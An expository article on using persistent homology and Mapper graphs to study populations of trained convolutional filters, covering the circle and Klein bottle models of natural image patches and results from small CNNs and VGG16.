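# What the topology of a network's convolutional filters can and cannot say about how the network works

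## Filter populations, barcodes, Mapper graphs and circuits

A convolutional neural network is a program, used mostly on images, that slides small arrays of numbers called filters across its input. Training adjusts these numbers until the network's answers match the labels on a large set of example images. This produces thousands of filters whose purpose no one specified. Some researchers study a few filters at a time and trace the connections between them. Others treat each filter as a point in space and study the shape of the whole set using topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with connectedness and holes.

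In many trained networks, the point cloud of a layer's filters contains a circle made up of edge detectors at every orientation. How much we can learn from this circle about how the layer computes depends on exactly what the points are and what the topological methods do to them.

### The weights of one layer

A grey image enters the network as one grid of numbers, a colour image as three. Each grid is a channel. A convolutional layer turns a stack of input channels into a stack of output channels, and its weights fit into a single four-dimensional array, the weight tensor W, of size output channels × input channels × k × k. In the networks that matter most here, k is 3. The value of output channel j at position (a, b) is

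y_j(a, b) = ReLU( c_j + Σ_i Σ_{u,v} W[j, i, u, v] · x_i(a + u, b + v) )

where x_i is the i-th input channel, c_j is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero.

A kernel is the block of all weights that connect one output channel j to the previous layer. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, describe the same block as a filter tensor of size height × width × input channels. A spatial filter is the k × k grid of weights within a kernel that applies to a single input channel i. Many authors call both kernels and spatial filters "filters", which often causes confusion. A unit is the output channel itself, treated as one feature detector that gives a response at every position.

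A layer that reads 64 channels and produces 32, with k = 3, has 32 kernels of 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights each. Each kernel splits into 64 spatial filters, so the layer contains 32 × 64 = 2,048 spatial filters. Each is a list of nine numbers, or a point in nine-dimensional space. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, trained 100 networks with a layer of this size and pooled the results, for 204,800 points. The first layer of the same networks reads a grey image with one channel, so each of its 64 kernels is a single spatial filter, for 6,400 points across all the networks. Before any analysis, they subtracted the mean from each spatial filter and rescaled the result, so that a strong and a faint copy of the same pattern landed on the same point.

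Such a pool is a filter population. It is an unordered set of spatial filters, without the labels i and j that record which units each filter connects.

### What an explanation of a circuit contains

Those labels are central to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network does from its internal parts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sets out a programme for this using InceptionV1, an image classifier. It describes the network as a graph with units as nodes and weights as edges, and defines a circuit as a set of tightly linked units together with the weights between them. The term is most useful when the set carries out an identifiable computation. In a convolutional layer, the edge between two units is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, and this grid is a spatial filter. So the 2,048 points in the topologist's cloud are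 the 2,048 edges between 64 units and 32 units, with no record of which units each edge connects.

An explanation in this style has to state what each unit detects, which weights enable it to do so, and what would happen if those weights changed. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence, four about a unit's responses and three about weights. To study the responses, one can generate an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible, collect the photographs that activate it in practice, test it on artificial drawings, or rotate a photograph and see whether a neighbouring unit starts responding as the first stops. Families of units that share a pattern at different rotations are a case of equivariance. To study the weights, one can check whether the incoming weights amount to a recognisable method of detection, whether later units use the response in a way that fits, and whether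 a version with every weight set by hand behaves like the trained one. Their general test is that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will change.

Even the best-understood units have many small incoming weights whose role has not been explained. Some units also detect more than one thing. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The working assumption that each unit detects one feature therefore holds often, but not always.

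A circle of spatial filters is a different kind of evidence, because it describes the filters as a population without regard to which units they connect. This may not matter much in the first layer, where every spatial filter is applied directly to the image. In the second layer, a spatial filter with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right responds where the activity of one particular input unit decreases from left to right. Whether that is related to an edge in the image depends on what the input unit detects.

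### Persistent homology on twelve points

Topologists count holes with Betti numbers. β₀ is the number of separate pieces, β₁ the number of independent loops, and β₂ the number of voids, like the hollow inside a ball. A circle has β₀ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0. A finite set of points has no loops, however they are arranged, so one must first build a shape from the points.

The usual construction is the Vietoris–Rips complex. Choose a distance ε and draw an edge between every two points that are at most ε apart. Wherever three points are all within ε of one another, fill in the triangle; wherever four are, fill in the tetrahedron, and continue in the same way for larger groups. A loop now counts towards β₁ if it is a closed path of edges that does not bound a patch of filled triangles. Two loops count as one if filled triangles make up the difference between them. (In the formal version, which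 Ballester and colleagues give, homology is the space of cycles divided by the space of boundaries, and the Betti number is its dimension.)

In *Barcodes*, a survey of the method, Ghrist argues that it is a mistake to look for the best value of ε. In his example, a ring-shaped cloud of points, the large hole in the middle has already filled in by the time ε is large enough to close the small accidental holes within the ring. Persistent homology instead increases ε from zero and tracks every feature along the way. Edges and triangles never leave the complex once they have joined it, so one can recognise a loop at one scale as the same loop at the next. The output is a barcode, with one bar for each piece, loop or void, running from the distance at which it appears to the distance at which it disappears. The length of the bar is the feature's lifetime.

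Suppose twelve points are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1. Two points m steps apart on the circle lie at a straight-line distance of 2 sin(15° × m), so only six distances occur: 0.518, 1, 1.414, 1.732, 1.932 and 2. The complex can change only at these values.

| Distance ε | Points joined | β₀ | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.518 | none | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.518 to 1.732 | up to 1, 2, then 3 steps apart | 1 | 1 | 0 |
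| 1.732 to 1.932 | up to 4 steps apart | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.932 to 2 | up to 5 steps apart | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and above | all | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.518, twelve edges appear together and join the twelve pieces into one closed ring, so the loop's bar begins. At 1, each run of three consecutive points becomes a filled triangle, which thickens the ring into a band but leaves the hole in the middle open. At 1.414, the band gets thicker. At 1.732, which is 2 sin 60°, edges join points four steps apart. If the points are numbered from 0 to 11, the triangle with corners 0, 4 and 8 now has all three sides. This is the first kind of triangle that reaches all the way around the circle, and filling it covers the hole. The loop's bar ends there, with a lifetime of 1.732 − 0.518, or about 1.21.

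The table lists three voids, even though a circle does not enclose anything. The voids come from four triangles like 0–4–8, one for each starting point from 0 to 3. The first is enough to cover the hole, and each of the other three forms a closed shell with it. *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (Adamaszek and Adams, 2015) gives the general theorem, which yields exactly three voids for twelve points at this scale. It also shows that for a complete circle the complex turns into spheres of dimension 3, 5, 7 and so on as the distance grows, before it becomes solid. These extra features come from the rule for filling in, which checks only pairs of points, so a barcode can contain short bars that correspond to nothing in the underlying shape.

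Adding points to the circle lengthens the loop's bar because the loop appears at a smaller scale. With 100 equally spaced points, the loop appears at 0.063 and disappears at about 1.75. With more points, its lifetime approaches √3, about 1.73. The lifetime therefore depends on both the size of the circle and how well the data fill it. The same calculation applies to any filters of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin.

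### What a barcode guarantees

The main guarantee is stability. *Geometric Bounds for Persistence* (2024) puts it informally: if two spaces have similar shape and size, their barcodes are close. The exact statement for Vietoris–Rips complexes, which *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) credits to Chazal and colleagues, is

d_B(barcode of P, barcode of P′) ≤ 2 · d_GH(P, P′)

Here d_GH, the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, measures how far two point sets are from having the same pairwise distances. The bottleneck distance, d_B, is the largest shift needed to match the bars of one barcode to those of the other, where short bars may go unmatched. If noise moves each of the twelve points by at most 0.05, each end of the loop's bar moves by at most 0.1, so its lifetime stays above 1.01.

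A single stray point can change the hole's lifetime much more. Adding a thirteenth point at the centre of the circle reduces it from 1.21 to 0.48. The new point is at distance 1 from all the others, so at ε = 1 it connects to each of them, and the triangles it forms with each pair of neighbouring points fill the hole. This large drop is consistent with the theorem, because the new point is far from all the old ones.

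Researchers therefore commonly discard sparse points first. A density filtration measures the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour and keeps only the fraction p of points with the smallest distances. With k = 2, this distance is 0.518 for the twelve points on the ring and 1 for the one at the centre, so keeping the densest twelve of the thirteen restores the circle. For their first-layer population, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson set k = 200 and p = 0.3, which reduces 6,400 filters to 1,920. Thinning the data also makes the computation more manageable, since 2,048 points can form about 1.4 billion triangles. But the stability theorem applies to the points that go into the calculation, so it does not protect against a poor choice of k or p.

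Adamaszek and Adams recount a recovery result due to Hausmann and Latschev. If the points lie densely enough along a smooth closed shape, then at a sufficiently small scale the complex has the same holes as the shape. With real filters, nobody knows beforehand whether such a shape exists or what scale would be small enough, so people fall back on long bars. Neither theorem settles how long a bar must be to mean anything, which is a statistical question.

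A barcode also leaves out a lot of information. Ghrist describes it as a Betti number that varies with scale, with no information about the finer structure of the homology. It depends only on the distances between points. A single long bar shows that there is a loop, but not which filters lie on it or what they look like.

### Mapper on the same twelve points

Mapper keeps that information. Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson (2007) introduced it in *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* as a way to turn a large cloud of points into a small graph, and they prioritised making the image easy to understand over making it fully accurate. The user chooses a lens, a function that gives each point one, two or three numbers, and covers the range of the lens with overlapping bins. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby points within each bin. Each group becomes a node, and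 an edge joins two nodes if their groups share a point.

For the twelve points, the lens is the horizontal coordinate x, which runs from −1 to 1. The three bins are −1 to −0.4, −0.6 to 0.6, and 0.4 to 1. The clustering links any two points less than 0.6 apart.

- The left bin holds five points, which form a single arc and so one node. The right bin is its mirror image.
- The middle bin holds six points, three at the top of the circle and three at the bottom. The two arcs are far apart, so they become two nodes.
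- The left arc shares one point with the top arc and one with the bottom arc. So does the right arc.

The result is four nodes joined in a ring. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (Kibisi, Abawonse and Woukeng, 2026) works through nearly the same example and adds that, without the clustering step, the three bins become the nodes and the graph is a path with no loop.

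Other settings also lose the loop. Raising the linking distance to 1.8 merges the top and bottom arcs, which gives the path again. Shrinking the bins until they share no points leaves four isolated nodes. If the lens is the distance from the centre of the circle, every point has the value 1, so they all fall into the same bin and the graph is a single node.

In return, each node has a list of member filters. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson average the spatial filters in neighbouring nodes and print the averages as 3 × 3 patches beside the graph, so readers can see how the pattern changes around a loop. Their lenses are the first two principal components, the two directions in which the cloud spreads most. In most of their graphs, neighbouring bins overlap by two thirds.

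### What a Mapper graph guarantees

The theoretical counterpart of a Mapper graph is the Reeb graph of the same lens. A Reeb graph is formed from a continuous shape by taking all the points at which the lens has a given value, shrinking each connected piece of that set to a single point, and repeating this for every value. For a circle with the x-coordinate as the lens, the result is a loop. Carrière and Oudot (2015), in *Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper*, show that Mapper with a single lens gives a pixelated version of the Reeb graph. They can predict from the positions of the bins which of the Reeb graph's branches and holes appear in the Mapper graph, and they show that the Mapper graph converges to the Reeb graph as the bins shrink.

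Later work deals with finite samples. *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper* (2017) gives a statistical method for choosing Mapper's settings. *Building confidence regions for Reeb graphs using the interleaving distance* (Pegoraro, Conforti and Carrière, 2026) constructs confidence regions for the Reeb graph itself and treats the Mapper graph as a coarser version of it. These results all depend on the choice of lens, a limitation that *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (2026) states directly. If the lens is distance from the centre, the Reeb graph of a circle is a single point, so even an accurate Mapper graph misses the loop.

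Guarantees for Mapper cover the filter studies less well than this may suggest. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson wrote in 2018 that such guarantees were not yet available. The sharper results since then concern one lens, but Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson used two. Carrière and Oudot cite a convergence theorem by Munch and Wang for several lenses, but it describes the limit as bins get ever smaller, not the graph at any particular setting. According to *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms* (2019), all known clustering methods are unstable to some degree, and Mapper inherits this instability. The paper proposes a score for finding ranges of settings where the output is reliable.

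In *Any Graph is a Mapper Graph*, Alvarado, Belton and colleagues (2024) prove that for any data set and any graph, some choice of lens and bins makes Mapper produce exactly that graph, provided there are at least as many data points as the graph has edges and isolated nodes. The 2,048 spatial filters of a single layer could therefore produce a circle, a figure of eight or any other graph with no more than 2,048 edges and isolated nodes in total. They concede that their first construction is contrived, and nobody would choose such a lens by accident. Still, a loop in a Mapper graph is weak evidence unless we know the lens, the bins and the clustering rule, and the loop survives some changes to them. Singh and colleagues already recommended varying the coarseness of the bins for this reason. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson also check their results with barcodes, which do not depend on the lens,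 but for most populations they compute them on points that a density filtration has already selected.

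## Circles and a Klein bottle in small patches of natural images

Researchers found the circle of edges in photographs about ten years before anyone looked for it in trained networks. A 3 × 3 patch of a greyscale photograph is a point in the same nine-dimensional space as a 3 × 3 spatial filter. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson describe the shapes they found in trained filters as strongly reminiscent of the patch results. The models and their formulas come from the patches, but whether networks copy these shapes from their training images is a separate question.

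### From photographs to points on a sphere

For *The Nonlinear Statistics of High-Contrast Patches in Natural Images* (2003), Lee, Pedersen and Mumford used 4,167 photographs that van Hateren and van der Schaaf had taken in and around Groningen. They drew 5,000 random patches from each photograph and kept the 1,000 with the highest contrast, about 4.2 million in total. Without this selection, nearly uniform patches would dominate, because most photographs contain large areas of almost constant brightness.

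They then processed each patch in four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of each pixel's brightness. Doubling the light on a scene now adds the same constant to all nine numbers.
2. Subtract the mean, which removes that constant.
3. Divide by the contrast, √(Σ (x_i − x_j)²), where the sum runs over the twelve pairs of pixels that share a side.
4. Write the result as a mixture of eight fixed patterns, each with contrast 1, and use the eight amounts as coordinates.

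Suppose every row of a 3×3 patch has log-brightness 5, 6, 7. Subtracting the mean gives −1, 0, 1. Six of the twelve pairs of adjacent pixels differ by 1 and six by 0, so the contrast is √6. A patch with rows 2, 6, 10 becomes −4, 0, 4, with contrast 4√6. Dividing each patch by its contrast takes both to the same point.

Removing the mean leaves eight free dimensions, and fixing the contrast leaves seven. The patches therefore lie on a 7-dimensional sphere in 8-dimensional space, just as the surface of a ball in 3-dimensional space is 2-dimensional. The distance between two patches is the angle between them. Of the eight patterns, the four that matter most here are the x gradient, in which every row is proportional to −1, 0, 1; the x stripe, in which every row is proportional to 1, −2, 1; and the y gradient and y stripe, which are the same two patterns turned by 90°.

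The patches are scattered over the whole sphere, but very unevenly. Lee and colleagues divided the sphere into 17,520 cells and found that half of the patches fall in cells that make up less than 6% of its volume. The most crowded cells contain blurred edges, so the researchers computed the patch a camera would record for an ideal straight edge at every orientation and every distance from the patch's centre. These computed patches form a two-dimensional surface. Half of the natural patches lie within 26° of it, a region that takes up 9% of the sphere.

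The processing alone does not produce this result. When Lee and colleagues applied the same steps to about 790,000 patches of range images, in which each pixel records distance instead of brightness, the points clustered tightly around patches with only two values.

### One loop, then five

Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues studied the shape of the densest patches in *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images* (2008). *Topology and Data* (Carlsson, 2009) describes the experiments in more detail. The team drew 50,000 patches from the full set and applied a density filtration, keeping the 30% whose 300th nearest neighbour was closest. To save computation, they used a witness complex instead of the Vietoris–Rips complex. A witness complex takes a small number of the points as corners, here 50, and uses the others only to decide which corners to join.

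The barcode had one long bar for β₁. The bar reappeared when they changed the corners or drew a new sample. They then looked for a family of patches that would explain the loop, and found linear gradients at every angle:

x cos θ + y sin θ

Here x and y each take the values −1, 0 and 1 across the patch. The patches given by the formula form the primary circle. In the sphere's coordinates, they are all the mixtures of the x gradient and the y gradient, and they form a perfect circle because the formula's contrast is √6 at every θ. This agrees with the earlier edge surface, a ring-shaped band that also has one loop.

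When k was 15 instead of 300, with 30% of the patches still kept, the barcode had five long bars. The choice of k affects which patches count as dense. A patch on a thin, crowded curve has 15 neighbours very close by, but its 300 nearest neighbours may include patches in the emptier space around the curve. A small k can therefore reveal fine structures that a large k hides.

Five loops do not have to mean five circles. Carlsson acknowledges that several shapes would fit, and the one the team settled on has only three. Besides the primary circle, it contains two secondary circles:

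c x² + d x and c y² + d y, with c² + d² = 1

With c = 0 and d = 1, the first formula gives a vertical edge, dark on the left and light on the right. With c = 1 and d = 0, it gives x², a dark vertical line between light sides. After subtracting the mean, each row of this patch is 1/3, −2/3, 1/3. Further around the circle are the reversed edge, then a light line between dark sides, and then the first edge again. So this circle consists of all mixtures of the x gradient and the x stripe. It meets the primary circle only at the x gradient and its negative. The other secondary circle meets the primary circle at the y gradient and its negative. The two secondary circles have no pattern in common.

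The number of loops follows from this. There are four crossing points. They cut the primary circle into four arcs and each secondary circle into two, which makes eight arcs. Three arcs are enough to connect the four points without closing a loop, and each of the remaining five then closes one more. In general, a connected network of arcs has

arcs − points + 1 = 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 loops.

Finding five loops does not by itself establish the model, because five circles joined at a single point also have five loops. Carlsson says the team confirmed informally that the dense patches look as the model predicts. Later work with other settings and methods also supports the model. *Topology-Preserving Dimensionality Reduction via Interleaving Optimization* (2022) took a new sample of 50,000 patches, kept 40% of them with k = 5, and again found five robust loops. *Nudged Elastic Band in Topological Data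 Analysis* (2011) built a network of paths through the densest regions. It found the four most common patches at the strictest density threshold, the primary circle through them at a lower threshold, and all three circles at a still lower one.

### A surface that contains all three circles

Nothing in the formulas for the secondary circles requires the x or y direction. Replacing x by a gradient in any direction gives a secondary circle at that orientation. All of these circles together form a surface:

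p(x, y) = c(ax + by)² + d(ax + by), with a² + b² = 1 and c² + d² = 1

The pair (a, b) = (cos θ, sin θ) sets the direction in which the patch varies. The pair (c, d) = (cos φ, sin φ) sets the balance between line and edge. Two angles that each run through a full circle describe a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. But some pairs of angles give the same patch. Reversing the direction changes the sign of ax + by, which leaves the squared term alone and flips the linear one. Flipping d as well restores the original polynomial:

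The parameters (a, b, c, d) and (−a, −b, c, −d) describe the same patch. In angles, these are (θ, φ) and (θ + π, 2π − φ).

According to Sheng (2026), in *From the Topology of Natural Images to Topological CNNs*, Carlsson and colleagues proved that no other parameter values coincide, even after sampling at only nine pixels and normalising.

Values of θ between 0 and π therefore cover every patch. The patches can be laid out as a rectangle, with θ running from left to right and φ from bottom to top. The top edge joins the bottom edge directly, since φ = 0 and φ = 2π are the same angle, and this makes a tube. The right end of the tube joins the left end with φ reversed, so the result is a Klein bottle rather than a torus. A Klein bottle is a closed surface with no distinct inside and outside, and it cannot fit into three-dimensional space without passing through itself.

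| Circle | Where it lies | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | c = 0, so φ = π/2 or 3π/2 | edges at every orientation |
| First secondary | θ = 0 | vertical edges and vertical lines |
| Second secondary | θ = π/2 | horizontal edges and horizontal lines |

The primary circle appears in the rectangle as two horizontal segments that join into one closed curve. A path that reaches the right side at φ = π/2 re-enters on the left at φ = 3π/2 and returns to its start after crossing the rectangle a second time. Each secondary circle is a vertical line that crosses both segments, which gives the four crossing points. Cutting the surface along all three circles leaves four rectangular pieces.

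### How the void appeared

*Topology Applied to Machine Learning* (2021) presents the circle, the three circles and the Klein bottle as the shapes of one data set at successive levels of resolution. Finding the Klein bottle took more work than this summary suggests. A Klein bottle should add a bar for β₂, which counts voids, to the barcode, but Carlsson reports that keeping 40% or 50% of the 50,000 patches at k = 15 produced no void.

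The team then returned to the full set of 4.2 million patches and kept the densest 10% with k = 100. This is a finer setting than k = 15 in the sample of 50,000, because the effect of k depends on the number of points. The equivalent of that earlier setting in the full set is roughly k = 1,260. A sample of 10,000 patches from the densest 10% showed the three circles clearly, but still no void.

They reasoned that the sample must have too few points in some regions of the surface, most likely those representing slanted lines, (ax + by)² with a and b both nonzero. They picked 30 such points at random from the model, found the nearest real patches among the densest 10%, and added those patches to the sample. The barcode then had one piece, two loops and one void over roughly the same range of scales, as expected for a Klein bottle.

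The added patches are real data, so the gaps are not empty. But the team used the model to choose them, so this barcode is weaker evidence than the earlier two, for which the team selected points without a model. Sheng lists the void as a finding at k = 100 and 10% without mentioning the additions. Ghrist describes the barcodes for voids as more volatile when the settings change. *Move Schedules* (2021) reports evidence that does not depend on barcodes: around 60% of the high-contrast patches lie in a neighbourhood of the Klein bottle that would hold only about 21% of them if they were spread evenly over the sphere. Carlsson concludes that the patches concentrate around a Klein bottle, with much lower density near the slanted lines.

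### Telling a Klein bottle from a torus

A torus also has one piece, two loops and one void, so the team repeated the calculation with different coefficients to distinguish it from a Klein bottle. Computing homology involves multiplying edges and triangles by these coefficients and checking which combinations cancel. The result can depend on the arithmetic, because two ones cancel modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, but not modulo 3, where 1 + 1 = 2.

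If we choose a direction of travel around a secondary circle and increase θ from 0 to π, the circle slides along the Klein bottle and comes back running the other way. The start and end of the sweep then add up, so the boundary of the swept surface is twice the circle. On a torus, a circle that slides all the way around comes back unchanged, so the start and end cancel.

The surface's boundary is twice the circle, which is zero modulo 2. The surface therefore has no boundary and counts as enclosing a void, while the circle remains an unfilled loop. Modulo 3, twice the circle is not zero, so the surface is not closed and the void disappears. The loop also disappears, because counting the surface twice gives a boundary of four times the circle, which equals the circle modulo 3.

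| Surface | Arithmetic | β₀ | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | modulo 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Torus | modulo 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Klein bottle | modulo 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Klein bottle | modulo 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These numbers also follow from the three-circle model, which has five loops before the four rectangular pieces are put back. Modulo 2, three of the pieces each fill a loop and the fourth encloses the void, which leaves two loops. Modulo 3, all four pieces fill loops, which leaves one.

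Carlsson reports that, for the enlarged patch sample, the calculation modulo 3 agreed with the Klein bottle and ruled out the torus. *An Extended Topological Model For High-Contrast Optical Flow* (2026) recounts a proposal that patches of optical flow, which record motion across an image, do lie on a torus, with one circle of patches for each direction in which the camera can move.

### Why the secondary circles are horizontal and vertical

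The Klein bottle contains a secondary circle at every orientation, but only two are densely populated enough to show up in the barcode. Lee and colleagues had already seen a similar preference among edges, whose density peaks at horizontal and vertical orientations. One cause Carlsson considers is that upright and level objects are common, partly because they are more stable than slanted ones. The other is that the camera has square pixels in rows and columns, which could favour patterns aligned with them.

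These two causes predict the same thing in ordinary photographs, because the pixel rows are level. Turning the camera by 45° makes their predictions differ. If the pixel grid is responsible, the secondary circles should stay aligned with the pixel rows and columns. If the scene is responsible, they should follow the true vertical and horizontal, which now run diagonally across each patch. Ghrist reports that Carlsson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a camera held at this angle, and that the circles followed the true vertical and horizontal. He concludes that gravity appears to matter more than the pixel grid.

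The test suggests that the scene is the main cause, though Ghrist reports it in a single sentence, without the barcodes or the number of photographs. It does not rule out a smaller effect from the grid, and Carlsson, writing after the experiment, still believed that both contribute. He adds that the three circles also appear in 5 × 5 patches, where the finer sampling should weaken any bias from the pixels.

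## What barcodes and Mapper graphs showed in trained kernels

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018, revised 2019) treated trained filters much as earlier researchers had treated image patches, and looked for the same circles. Their companion paper, *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning* (Carlsson and Gabrielsson, 2018), repeats many of the results, adds details and dates some events differently. These two papers are the founding evidence on the topology of filter populations, and most of that evidence comes from networks with only one or two convolutional layers.

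### The networks and the settings

They trained one design on MNIST, which has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as ships and dogs. Both designs normally have two convolutional layers of 3 × 3 filters, with 64 output channels in the first and 32 in the second. Each of these layers is followed by max-pooling, which slides a small window across every channel and keeps only the largest value at each position. The two designs also use different training methods, so any difference between the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results may not be due to the images alone.

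Training runs in iterations. In each one, the network sees a batch of a little over 120 images and adjusts its weights slightly.

Each Mapper graph has a resolution and a gain. The resolution is the number of bins, and the gain g sets the overlap between neighbouring bins to 1 − 1/g, so gains of 2 and 3 give overlaps of one half and two thirds. Before clustering, the software divides each of the nine coordinates by its variance across the population. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson print only the graphs that use principal components as lenses, partly because these often looked best, but they say their results also hold for other lenses.

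### Handwritten digits

After 40,000 iterations, the 100 MNIST networks classified about 99% of the test images correctly. The densest 1,920 of their 6,400 first-layer filters form a ring in the Mapper graph, and the average patches around the ring are edges that rotate step by step through every orientation. The barcode has one long bar for β₀ and one for β₁, which confirms that there is a loop, and the patches identify it as the primary circle. In *Using Topological Data Analysis to Understand the Behavior of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a blog post about the same work, Carlsson notes that horizontal and vertical edges are over-represented on the circle.

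The circle still appeared after several changes to the network's design. Networks with a single convolutional layer gave almost identical graphs and barcodes. The circle also appeared when the second layer had 8 or 16 channels instead of 32, and when the first had 256 instead of 64. All these networks had 3 × 3 filters and learned from the same digits, so the results provide little evidence about other filter sizes or other images.

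The circle nearly disappears in the second layer, where Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found only a very weak one even among the densest 10% of the 204,800 filters. Carlsson and Gabrielsson describe a more diffuse Mapper graph with some edge-like patches, and report that the barcodes did not confirm a loop.

### Photographs in grey and in colour

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson converted the CIFAR-10 images to grey and trained 100 networks with two convolutional layers, which reached about 77% accuracy, and 48 networks with one, which reached about 69%. The Mapper graph of the first layer has five clusters instead of a ring for both kinds of network. Only the one-layer networks have clusters of horizontal and vertical lines. The researchers found no significant primary circle in the first layer of either kind, so a network can learn from photographs without forming a visible circle there.

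For the second layer of the two-layer networks, the barcode of the pooled filters at 50,000 iterations does support a loop. A Mapper graph identifies the loop as the primary circle and also shows some weaker structures. This graph uses the 2,048 second-layer filters of a single network, which suggests that one network can learn the whole circle. A circle in the pooled filters alone could in principle come from each network supplying a different arc. The researchers still needed many networks to get a clear barcode.

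So in networks trained on digits, the circle is strong in the first layer and weak in the second, while in those trained on grey photographs it is missing from the first and present in the second. Carlsson and Gabrielsson also found a "bullseye" in the second layer, a patch whose centre contrasts with everything around it. The Klein bottle model doesn't include this patch, because each of the model's patterns varies in only one direction, while a bullseye varies in all directions from the centre.

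In networks trained on colour images, the circle reappears in the first layer. Each of the 64 kernels there contains three spatial filters, one per colour channel, so 60 networks supply 11,520 filters. These networks reached about 81% accuracy after 100,000 iterations. For the densest 14% of the filters at k = 200, the barcode has a loop as persistent as the one from MNIST, and the Mapper graph shows the primary circle. The circle also appears when the filters for the red, green and blue channels are analysed separately. The second layer's barcode supports a loop about as well as it did for grey images.

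With k = 100 and the densest 35%, the same first-layer filters form the three-circle model. The Mapper graph has a strong outer circle and two weaker ones, which each cross the outer circle twice but do not touch each other. The secondary circles in image patches likewise appeared only at a smaller k. For the filters, however, the researchers also kept more than twice as many points, so either change could be responsible. The three-circle model requires five loops, but Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson do not say how many long bars appear in the barcode printed beside the graph. They describe the circles from the graph.

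It is also slightly unclear how many networks the colour experiment used. The text gives 60, but the caption for the three circles gives 100. The text also gives a total of 204,800 second-layer filters, which would require 100 networks, since 60 would have only 122,880.

### An unexpected circle

The most surprising result came from 11,808 filters in 82 colour networks without max-pooling, each with a single convolutional layer of 48 channels. The densest 32% of the filters form two circles that cross at two points. These points cut the circles into four arcs, and a connected network of four arcs and two points has 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 independent loops, which matches the three in the barcode.

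The weaker of the two circles is the primary circle. The stronger one mixes edges and lines with more complicated patterns, and Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson call it "a strange circle we have not seen before". It does not match any of the circles found in image patches.

The experiment does not establish that the missing pooling step caused this circle, because these networks differed from the other colour networks in other ways too. They had one convolutional layer instead of two, fewer channels and less than a third of the training. A very similar circle also appeared in much larger networks that do use max-pooling.

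### VGG16 and VGG19

VGG16 is an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson analysed one copy that others had trained. Its first layer has only 3 × 64 = 192 spatial filters, too few for either method to show a clear shape. The later layers have far more, from 4,096 in layer 2 to 262,144 in each of the last five, so one network supplied enough filters to analyse.

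The primary circle is the dominant shape in the Mapper graphs of layers 2 to 12, but not in layer 13. Patches that do not fit the Klein bottle appear in layers 5, 6, 8, 11, 12 and 13. Carlsson and Gabrielsson emphasize the change with depth more. In their account, layers 2 and 3 contain only the primary circle, layer 4 adds line patches from the secondary circles, and the deeper layers add bullseyes and crossed lines.

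Both descriptions can be true, since new patterns can join a circle without displacing it. However, the pattern changes with depth differently in VGG19, a deeper network of the same family, where the circle that dominates layer 13 of VGG16 already dominates layer 5. This circle also closely resembles the strange one from the networks without pooling.

No barcode supports any of the VGG results. The table lists each finding from a fully trained network, with its settings and what the barcode added.

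| Filters analysed | k, p | Resolution, gain | Reported shape | Barcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, layer 1, 100 networks | 200, 0.3 | 30, 3 | primary circle | one long loop |
| MNIST, layer 2, 100 networks | 10, 0.1 | not stated | very weak circle | no loop confirmed |
| Grey CIFAR-10, layer 1, 100 networks | 200, 0.5 | 30, 3 | five clusters | none reported |
| Grey CIFAR-10, one-layer design, 48 networks | no filtration | 30, 3 | five clusters | none reported |
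| Grey CIFAR-10, layer 2, 100 networks | 15, 0.1 | no graph | circle | loop |
| Grey CIFAR-10, layer 2, one network | 75, 0.37 | 30, 3 | primary circle and weaker structures | none reported |
| Colour CIFAR-10, layer 1, 60 networks | 200, 0.14 | 30, 3 | primary circle | one long loop |
| The same filters | 100, 0.35 | 30, 3 | three circles | printed, loops not counted |
| Colour CIFAR-10, layer 2, 60 networks | 15, 0.1 | no graph | circle | loop |
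| Colour CIFAR-10 without pooling, 82 networks | 200, 0.32 | 30, 3 | two crossing circles | three loops |
| VGG16, layer 2 | 100, 0.4 | 30, 3 | primary circle | none reported |
| VGG16, layers 3 to 12 | 100, 0.3 | 30, 3 | primary circle, with other patches at depth | none reported |
| VGG16, layer 13 | 100, 0.3 | 30, 3 | a different circle | none reported |

The barcodes give evidence of loops in small networks, mostly in pools of 60 or more networks. The claims about deep networks, including the change from edges to bullseyes, rest only on Mapper graphs. The values of k and p also vary between populations, and neither paper gives a rule for choosing them.

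### When the circle appears during training

Carlsson and Gabrielsson also made Mapper graphs of CIFAR-10 networks early in training, up to iteration 2,000 for grey images and 1,500 for colour. Most of these graphs are flat sheets of nodes rather than rings. The researchers call them "carpets" and say that their overall shape, which results from using two lenses, is not interesting. Each node's colour shows how many filters it contains, and the researchers treat the crowded nodes as the real shape. The dates below are therefore judgements about where the crowded nodes lie, with no barcodes to check them.

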